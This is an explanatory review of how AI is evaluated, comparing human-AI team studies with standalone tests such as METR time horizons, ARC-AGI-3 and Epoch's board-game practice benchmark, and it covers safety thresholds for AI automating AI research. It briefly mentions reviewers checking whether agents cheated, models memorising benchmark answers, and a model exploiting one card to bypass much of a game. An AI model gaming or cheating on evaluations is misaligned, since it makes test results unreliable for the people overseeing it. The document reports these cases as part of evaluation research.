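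The most obvious objection to team evaluations is their cost. A lab can run an automated benchmark on every new version of a model, but it can't recruit a hundred radiologists each time. Kulveit and colleagues respond with three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks, which are cheap and fast, screen for basic capability.
2. Stand-ins for team evaluations, such as simulated users, let developers try out ways of collaborating at moderate cost.
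3. Evaluations with real participants are for systems close to deployment, or for establishing how well teams do in a new field.

This is a sensible way to save money, but the first tier could screen out the wrong systems. In the invented comparison above, a hospital that kept only the program with the best solo score would have rejected Q, which did best with three minutes of a radiologist's time. Setting a minimum score for entry to the second tier would be safer than ranking the systems.

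Kulveit and colleagues suggest software engineering for a first experiment. Participants would work on real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, in one of four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, or a person and an AI taking turns. Testers would count the issues resolved, assess code quality and measure the time taken. They would also record how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions and whether they are right to. Finally, they would test people without AI before and after the session to see whether their own skills changed.

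The design is good because it tests each partner alone, so it can measure synergy as well as augmentation. Comparing the two ways of working together would also show whether the procedure matters. Fixes for old GitHub issues are often public, though, and a model may have seen them in training. AI agents are also now very good at this kind of work, so the AI alone might resolve nearly every issue unless the organisers choose hard ones.

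*CentaurEval* (2025) is an existing team benchmark for programming. It compared 45 participants and 5 language models at four levels of human intervention. The models alone passed 0.67% of the time, people alone passed 18.89%, and people with AI passed 31.11%, a synergy of about 12 percentage points. But its "Collaboration-Necessary" problems were designed to defeat both people and models working alone. The result shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are in ordinary programming. Newer models would probably also do better alone.

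Other team benchmarks are at an earlier stage. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its own centaur evaluations are "currently being prepared". *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of labour-market tasks, cites Haupt and Brynjolfsson in arguing that people should be part of the evaluation.

### Trials with real people

Most of the practical experience with team evaluations comes from human uplift studies. These are usually randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI system and compare them with the rest. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

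People vary a lot in skill and motivation, which makes small differences hard to detect. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.)

| Difference to detect (*d*) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
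| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

A trial with 110 people can therefore detect an effect of a bit more than half a standard deviation. That may be enough to find out whether an AI system helps at all, but not to rank systems on a leaderboard, because two good systems may differ by much less. If one gives an augmentation of 0.5 and another 0.6, a trial would need about 3,200 people to tell them apart.

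Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers who study people have long dealt with variation. For example, each participant can do some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out. This needs far fewer people than comparing separate groups, although what participants learn in the first half may affect the second. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring this variation by testing how well an AI system adapts to different users.

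Differences in how well people use AI are particularly hard to account for because people are getting better at it. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a novice may gain little from AI today but much more after six months of practice. A trial can measure the effect on today's users, but a government deciding whether a model is safe to release may care about users in a few years.

It can also be hard to find the right participants. One researcher tested law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and researchers studying misuse can't recruit real terrorists. Choosing what to compare AI with is difficult too, since search engines and other everyday tools increasingly contain AI. Participants who are supposed to work without AI may secretly use it. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where participants usually can't get the drug on their own. Researchers can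 lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people admit to cheating and the researchers can exclude their data.

The AI can also change during the trial. In a cybersecurity study, a researcher noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues consider this the problem most specific to language models. Developers could solve it by guaranteeing access to a fixed version throughout a study.

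Team evaluations are hard to reproduce. Reviewers might want to see results with other models, but as one interviewee said, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." By the time researchers recruit a new group, the public may know more about using AI, so a change in the result could come from the people or the model. Running all the systems in the same trial avoids this problem but requires more participants.

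Two papers give quite different replies. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, argues that evaluators should repeat a procedure with fresh tasks instead of trying to reproduce results on a fixed benchmark. Fresh tasks make it harder for a model to do well by remembering the answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power, because a detailed description of how AI changes what people do is more useful than a yes or no answer. That makes sense for understanding why a system helps, but a hospital choosing between two products would still need to know which one leads to more correct readings.

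These methods are still new, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes advanced AI evaluation as having virtually no established standards of best practice. Paskov and colleagues recommend that policymakers rely on several studies with different designs, because no single uplift study can show that a system is safe.

### Simulated users

If language models could stand in for participants, team evaluations would be almost as cheap as solo ones. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker model in place of a human worker and found that the models best at doing a task were often not the best at helping with it. People might respond differently to the same help.

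*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace the participants in psychology and social science experiments with language models. In the largest comparison, of 156 studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Simulated participants are therefore bad at showing when something doesn't work, which people testing an AI assistant often want to know.

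Simulated users also tend to vary less than real people, and this alone can inflate a standardised effect. Suppose an AI system raises scores by 5 points. If real users' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standardised effect is 0.5, but if simulated users' scores have a standard deviation of 5, it is 1.0.

A more serious problem is that simulated users can be accurate in one condition and wrong in another. Suppose real people score 60 without AI and 70 with it. Simulated users might also score 60 without AI but reach 80 with it, because they follow good advice more readily than people do. The measured augmentation would then be twice the true value. Hullman and colleagues show that even small errors can distort results this way if they are related to what the researcher is studying. In one demonstration, a model predicted people's answers with 90% accuracy, but an estimate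 based on its predictions was off by roughly 30%.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found another limit when it tested Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments (and unrelated to centaur evaluations). Centaur predicted people's choices well in tasks it had been trained on, but it didn't behave like a person when it did the tasks itself. For example, it was more likely than people to persist with a choice that had stopped working. A simulated user has to get through a whole conversation by itself, so a model that predicts a person's next step well may still not simulate a user well.

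Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulations probably underrepresent the fatigue, emotion, bias and variety of real people, so they would use simulated users only for screening and early development. Hullman and colleagues likewise think simulations are useful for exploring ideas and finding faults in a study's design, but not for confirming a result without human data.

They also describe a compromise called statistical calibration, which combines many simulated participants with fewer real ones. In a simple version, a tester runs 1,000 simulated users and 70% of them solve a problem. The tester then recruits 100 real people and simulates each of them too. If 58% of the real people succeed and 68% of their simulated counterparts do, the simulation overestimates success by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 10 = 60%. If the real people are representative, this removes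 the bias on average. The estimate can also be more precise than one based on the 100 people alone, by an amount that depends on how closely the simulated users match the real ones. The correction may not apply to a new AI system, because the simulation's error could be different for that system, so developers would still need to recruit some people each time.

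## The case for evaluating AI without people

Simulated users save some of the cost of recruiting real ones. Testing the AI alone is even cheaper, and there are other reasons to do it.

Sometimes there is no person in the work either. If a hospital lets software clear obviously normal mammograms by itself, those patients depend on how well the software does alone, not on how well a radiologist would have done with its help. Developers want AI to do more work without people. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI still intends people to direct the intern and supervise the researcher, but the less they have to do, the closer the results of testing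 the AI alone will be to its results in use.

Testing AI alone is also useful for assessing dangers such as an agent that breaks into computers by itself, since a cautious human partner might keep the test from showing what the agent can do.

Evaluating AI without people is also faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it tests a model with about 1,000 runs. These could in theory take about a day, but the process takes at least a week or two because software breaks and reviewers have to check whether the AI cheated. That is still faster than recruiting a hundred radiologists, and speed matters when models change quickly. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Results from a six-month trial of Opus 4.5 would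 have arrived after Anthropic had replaced it.

However, a test that is easy to repeat can also leak into training data. SWE-bench is a set of real bugs from public code. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models can often identify the faulty file from the bug description alone, but do so much less often with code from outside the benchmark. This suggests that the models have memorized some of the answers.

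Finally, when the AI is the stronger partner, a team score may mostly measure the person. Imagine radiologists who get 80 scans out of 100 right alone, and who can't tell when the software is right. They follow it in a fixed share of cases, chosen more or less at random, and otherwise use their own judgment:

| Correct readings out of 100 (invented) | Program alone | Radiologists follow it 20% of the time | Radiologists follow it 80% of the time |
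|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| New program | 96 | 83.2 | 92.8 |

The new program is 6 points better, but with the cautious radiologists it adds only 1.2 points to the team's score. With the old program, replacing the cautious radiologists with trusting ones adds 6 points. A researcher who tested the new program at a cautious hospital and the old one at a trusting hospital would wrongly conclude that the old one was better. (Experiments often find that people working with a stronger AI do worse than the AI does alone.) Someone who wants to know which program is better should therefore look at the first column. But a hospital whose radiologists are cautious still needs to know the team's score of 83.2, because that is what its patients will get.

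### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement of AI working alone is the *time horizon*. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it in three steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.)
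2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software can check whether it succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)**

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

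Most jobs require an agent to succeed more than half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord in which the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which corresponds to *k* = 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. Continuing the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately, so this figure is only an illustration. But it shows why an agent with a long 50% horizon may still need someone to check its work.

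In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra, who works at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

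In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. People had to judge these designs, so standalone tests may lose some of their cost advantage as they move towards open-ended work.

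Margondai and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for the AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

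The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, though people often misread it as how long the AI can work by itself. The AI typically finishes a task several times faster than a person would. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do half of every kind of two-hour job. The tasks tested were also all self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse when the work is messier.

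### What a sound human baseline requires

METR tests AI alone but still needs people, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long they take to complete it. Other standalone scores need people too, since 70% on a test means little unless readers know how well people do on the same test. The people's score is called a *human baseline*.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* that evaluators should measure human scores as carefully as the AI's. Evaluators should decide which people the baseline should represent, recruit enough of them, and give them the same questions as the AI under comparable conditions. They should also publish enough detail for others to judge the comparison.

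Comparisons between AI and people can mislead, as a medical example discussed by Margondai and colleagues shows. An AI system diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 published cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the cases were unusually difficult, the physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines or ask colleagues. Doctors would normally do both when a case baffled them, so the 20% is a poor guide to how well they diagnose such patients in practice.

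The way human answers are scored can also affect whether a model appears to outperform experts. Experts scored 65% on GPQA's science questions, or 74% if mistakes they identified themselves don't count. A model that scored 70% would therefore be above or below the expert baseline depending on which figure was used.

For open-ended work, evaluators can have experts compare the AI's output with a professional's. OpenAI did this for 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations in a benchmark called GDPval, without telling the graders which was which. The graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. However, they often disagreed with each other, and OpenAI was evaluating its own models alongside other companies'.

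METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools it gives AI agents. These people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Counting only successful attempts can also make a task look easier than it is. If five people try it and only the fastest two finish, the average leaves out the three slower people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every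 version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

### Testing the AI system instead of the bare model

A middle option is to test a language model with its harness but without a person, since the model can't run a program or open a file on its own.

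METR works this way. It combines each model with a harness, tries it on a small set of practice tasks, fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs the main test. The harness may be a general one or a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR's horizons therefore measure AI systems, although people usually quote them as if they measured models alone. The difference between the two can be large, as it is in the scores on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3.

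The evaluator then has to choose a harness. Using the same one for every model makes it easier to tell which model is better, but that harness may suit some models badly. Giving each model the best available harness gives a better idea of how dangerous it could be, since an attacker could do the same. A business should test the harness it plans to buy. Including the harness removes one objection to standalone tests, that nobody uses a model by itself, but it doesn't settle whether to include people.

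### Thresholds for autonomous AI research

AI developers publish safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. One set of thresholds concerns AI research itself. If AI could improve AI without people, progress might become too fast for anyone to check that each new model was safe. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included these:

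| Developer | Thresholds in its 2025 framework, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant; at a higher level, AI research is fully automated |
| Google DeepMind | AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past; separately, AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

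Advocates of standalone tests can point to the thresholds for full automation, which concern what AI could do without human help. But the thresholds for assistance and faster progress concern a lab where people and AI work together, so testing the AI alone can't show whether the lab has reached them.

Anthropic let METR study the company's research in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders have to take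 much of the result on trust.

In the same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google's own work. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI's help is important but slower parts of the process still limit the overall speed.

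A high score on a standalone test can serve as an early warning, even for thresholds that the test can't measure directly. For example, a lab can only observe that research has sped up after it happens, but it can test a new model's research skills before its staff start using the model.

### How autonomously AI works now

The claim that AI's solo performance is its real performance depends on how often people leave it to work alone. The news site Decrypt reported that in October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At Google, at least, the share of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how autonomously it works.

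The success rate of OpenAI's agents varies a lot by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

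In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam estimates that models' 80% time horizons are only about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes in Google's, and that horizons based on benchmark scores for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may come from how Naam converts other benchmark scores into time horizons, or from real tasks that were impossible to complete.

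If Naam is right, tests on tidy tasks are a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to AI. But evaluators wouldn't necessarily need to include people. They could make standalone tests messier instead. OpenAI's 46% is a measure of how often AI succeeds without help on real work rather than benchmark tasks.

Usage data from outside the labs is harder to interpret. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classified 52% of tasks as augmenting people, also reports the longest tasks that users complete successfully with Anthropic's models. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these users choose suitable tasks, correct the AI and do some of the work themselves, so the result describes human-AI systems and is not a time horizon for the AI alone.

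### Why self-driving cars need both tests

Kulveit and colleagues reply that standalone tests measure something different from team evaluations. They agree that a self-driving car needs testing by itself, but even that car depends on people. Other drivers share the road with it, operators monitor fleets, and in some models the driver has to take over when the system reaches its limits.

Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 miles, and drivers do so in time nine times out of ten. The car then gets into trouble once every 10,000 miles. The developer improves it so it needs help only once every 10,000 miles. But drivers who rarely have to do anything pay less attention, and now they take over soon enough only half the time. The car now gets into trouble once every 20,000 miles, so the people inside are only twice as safe, even though the car is ten times better by the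 standalone measure.

A company might then want to use the improved car as a driverless taxi. With nobody to catch its failures, it would get into trouble once every 10,000 miles, so even an inattentive driver was catching half of them.

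## Do people still learn and adapt better than AI?

A self-driving car hands control to its driver when it reaches a situation it can't handle. Other workers may likewise still be needed alongside AI if they cope better with unfamiliar situations. But "learning" covers at least four different abilities, and people could be better than AI at some of them and worse at others.

Imagine a hospital with an AI system that reads mammograms. The hospital buys a new scanner that leaves a faint streak on some images, and the AI system keeps marking the streak as a possible cancer.

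| Kind of learning | What changes | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | The model's weights, before release | The developer uses a large number of scans to teach the model to read mammograms at all |
| Adaptation within one session | The model's context | A radiologist points out the streak, and the AI system ignores it for the rest of the session |
| Learning across sessions | Notes or other memory stored by the harness | The AI system saves a note about the streak and reads it the next morning |
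| Lasting change to the weights | The model's weights, after release | The developer retrains the model on images from the new scanner |

*Weights* are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model's *context* is the text and images it can process at once.

Engineers have to provide for each of the last three separately in an AI system, but people don't need separate machinery for them. A radiologist who works out what the streak is, for example, will probably still know next month without having written it down.

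### The argument from how children learn

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that AI still can't learn as people do. Children learn from birth and decide for themselves when to watch, try something or follow instructions. AI models learn "essentially nothing" after release. The paper describes their learning as "outsourced" to human experts, who choose the data, train the model in stages and build a new one if conditions change.

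They think this may explain part of why AI is hard to use in real life. Real work keeps producing cases unlike the training data. More data can't completely fix this, because there are always more rare cases and the world keeps changing, as it did when the hospital got a new scanner.

Their alternative combines two ways of learning with a controller that switches between them.

*System A* learns by observation. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and become worse at the others. The AI equivalent is to hide part of an example and train the model to predict it, which is how language models learn from text. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

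**L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar)**

where *x_in* is the part the model sees, *x_tar* is the part it has to predict and *L* measures the error. This works well with huge datasets. But someone has to choose the data, and it is hard to tell causes from coincidences just by watching.

*System B* learns by acting. Babies don't start walking by copying how adults do it. They roll, crawl and wobble until they find something that works. The AI equivalent is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to increase its expected total reward:

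**r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …**

Here *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning can find solutions nobody has thought of, but it often takes very many attempts, and someone has to specify the reward.

Learning by watching and learning by acting can help each other. A child who has watched how things move can predict what an action will do, and so needs fewer attempts. Being able to move around also lets the child find things worth watching.

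*System M* uses signals such as surprise and uncertainty to switch between learning activities, which include observing, acting, planning and replaying memories. A child copying another person needs this switching to watch the movement, try it, notice what went wrong and watch again. In current AI, engineers instead fix the order of training in advance.

To build such a system, Dupoux and colleagues suggest imitating evolution. An outer process would give an agent its starting point and its System M, let it learn for a simulated lifetime, score the result, then adjust the starting point and try again. Each lifetime would provide only one data point, so this could take millions of simulated lives. The researchers call their design a tentative blueprint and say that fully autonomous learning across many areas is probably decades away.

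Dupoux and colleagues' claim that released models learn nothing is true of the weights, but not of the AI system as a whole if it can use its context or notes to get better at a task. They mention research on models that adapt while running, but regard it as "minor variations" on a rigid system, compared with children who learn a whole language. To check who learns faster, they propose counting how many trials people and AI need to learn a new video game. A very similar test came out the same month, and AI caught up with people on it within half a year.

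### ARC-AGI-3 and learning a new game

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of actions it can take, but not the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test four abilities: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out what to aim for, and planning how to get there.

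People are good at learning and adapting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC tests, reports that over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games in a July 2025 preview and succeeded in most of them. The best AI system scored 12.58%. People can solve every game in the full version, though any one person might not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the benchmark, gives the formula for each completed level:

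**Score = (human actions / AI actions)²**

The human action count comes from a roughly median tester seeing the level for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that completed every level but took twice as many actions as people would score 25%. A low score can therefore mean that the AI failed most levels, or that it passed them but used many more actions than people did.

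The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Sol's result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to the harness. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past actions and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

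OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

That is a good reason when comparing models with each other. For comparing AI with people, OpenAI's version seems fairer, because people can remember what they were thinking on earlier moves.

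ARC Prize later began reporting results from both kinds of harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. Astra also took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, as the Brazilian technology site TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that other models had similar results by December.

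| Model | When | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | |

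Models improved greatly in this period, whichever harness is used for the comparison. The best score with the standard harness rose from 0.51% to 81.2% in nine months. By September, it was clear that the March results had not shown a lasting human advantage.

Scores also depended heavily on the harness. Changing it changed Argon's score by almost 48 points, more than the gap between any two of the last three models in the table when all three used the standard harness.

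Some harnesses do more than preserve a model's reasoning. Zeng and colleagues built one that has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. In July, it scored about 99% on the public games with Claude models, without any change to their weights. That score is somewhat inflated, because the team used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. People had also told the model how to approach the problem, so they may have done some of the adapting. But by September, a model was doing something similar without a harness designed for that purpose. ARC Prize found that Astra represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

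Small systems can do fairly well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open-source model on a single graphics card without internet access. Its weights were not trained on the test games. It learned each game only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, ideas it had ruled out and reusable scripts.

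The result is still a limited comparison with people. The score counts actions but not the thinking between them, and Astra's best run cost about $19,000. The score also compares models with a typical person rather than the best one. Developers may have trained their models on similar games after the launch, though people who play video games have had that kind of practice too.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as demands that real tasks share with the benchmark's games. That is reasonable, but a real job usually takes much longer to learn than one of these games, and whoever does it should learn from one day's mistakes to do better the next.

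### Getting better with practice

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI improves with practice by having it play a board game repeatedly. The game, Earthborne Rangers, is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. The part Epoch uses takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results in July. AI systems played the game 10 or 30 times and could take notes throughout. Epoch told them that only the final fifth of their attempts would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement. An expert had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, and all three models stayed far below that. Newer models scored somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started out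 better.

The agents' mistakes were quite basic. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and the day ends when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 per round, so their days lasted about 7.7 rounds, not much longer than the 5.3 rounds of random play. Players also choose a deck before they start, and Epoch counts 32 broad types. A sensible player would use the practice games to try several, but the agents tried very few.

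Epoch also gave the agents a guide written by an experienced player, which helped them achieve another 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. These agents were therefore better at using someone else's lessons than at finding their own, so people who know the work well and can explain it can still help.

Within a few months the picture had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. But a high score isn't proof of learning, because a model might have been good at the game from the start. Epoch therefore calculates a separate learning score:

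**Learning score = best of the two scored games after practice − best of two games without practice**

In July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three, so the July headline finding no longer holds. Epoch attributes the improvement to better note-taking.

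Astra also found a card that let it bypass much of the game. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing a researcher's work, mentions that Astra used this trick to get a perfect score on over half its attempts. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to test more than whether a model could find "one weird trick". The ban is understandable, but finding the trick was itself a kind of learning. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering how powerful it was.

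It is harder to tell whether people still gain more from practice. Epoch recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks, and 13 of them stayed long enough to be included. Because the same person can't learn the game twice, once with practice and once without, Epoch compared each person's last two games with their first two. People knew that the early games didn't count, so they may not have tried as hard to score points in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. But Epoch read the transcripts and didn't find anyone throwing early games away. The human and AI learning scores are therefore not directly comparable.

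There are also signs that the test underestimates AI. Generality Labs, which audited it in July, found no particular flaws in the game tasks but thought the set-up held the agents back. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch refused because it wanted to know whether agents would do this without being told, but it agreed that a more elaborate harness might produce more learning.

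Even a small setting could affect scores, such as how full an agent's context gets before the harness replaces older material with a summary. Summarizing sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, so no single setting would have been fair to both.

People may still learn better than AI over longer practice. Epoch tried giving agents 18 games, found that this added little compared with ten, and dropped the longer runs in September to save money. People can keep improving at a hard game for much longer than that, but it is unclear whether the newest models can too.

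Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which is a bit closer to ordinary work, lists 301 tasks in six sequences. The tasks in each sequence share something an agent can discover along the way, such as the layout of a codebase, the way an outbreak spreads or an opponent's strategy. Testers run each system once with memory of the earlier tasks and once without. The difference between the scores is the system's gain from experience.

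Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the earlier tasks kept in its context topped the leaderboard with a gain of 0.241, against 0.189 for GPT-5.4 with the same setup. Running Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, a more elaborate harness, produced the same gain but cost about $38.60 on average instead of $30.43. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* says the agents' main weaknesses were that they relied too much on what they had seen most recently or failed to reuse what they had learned, and that dedicated memory software didn't solve this.

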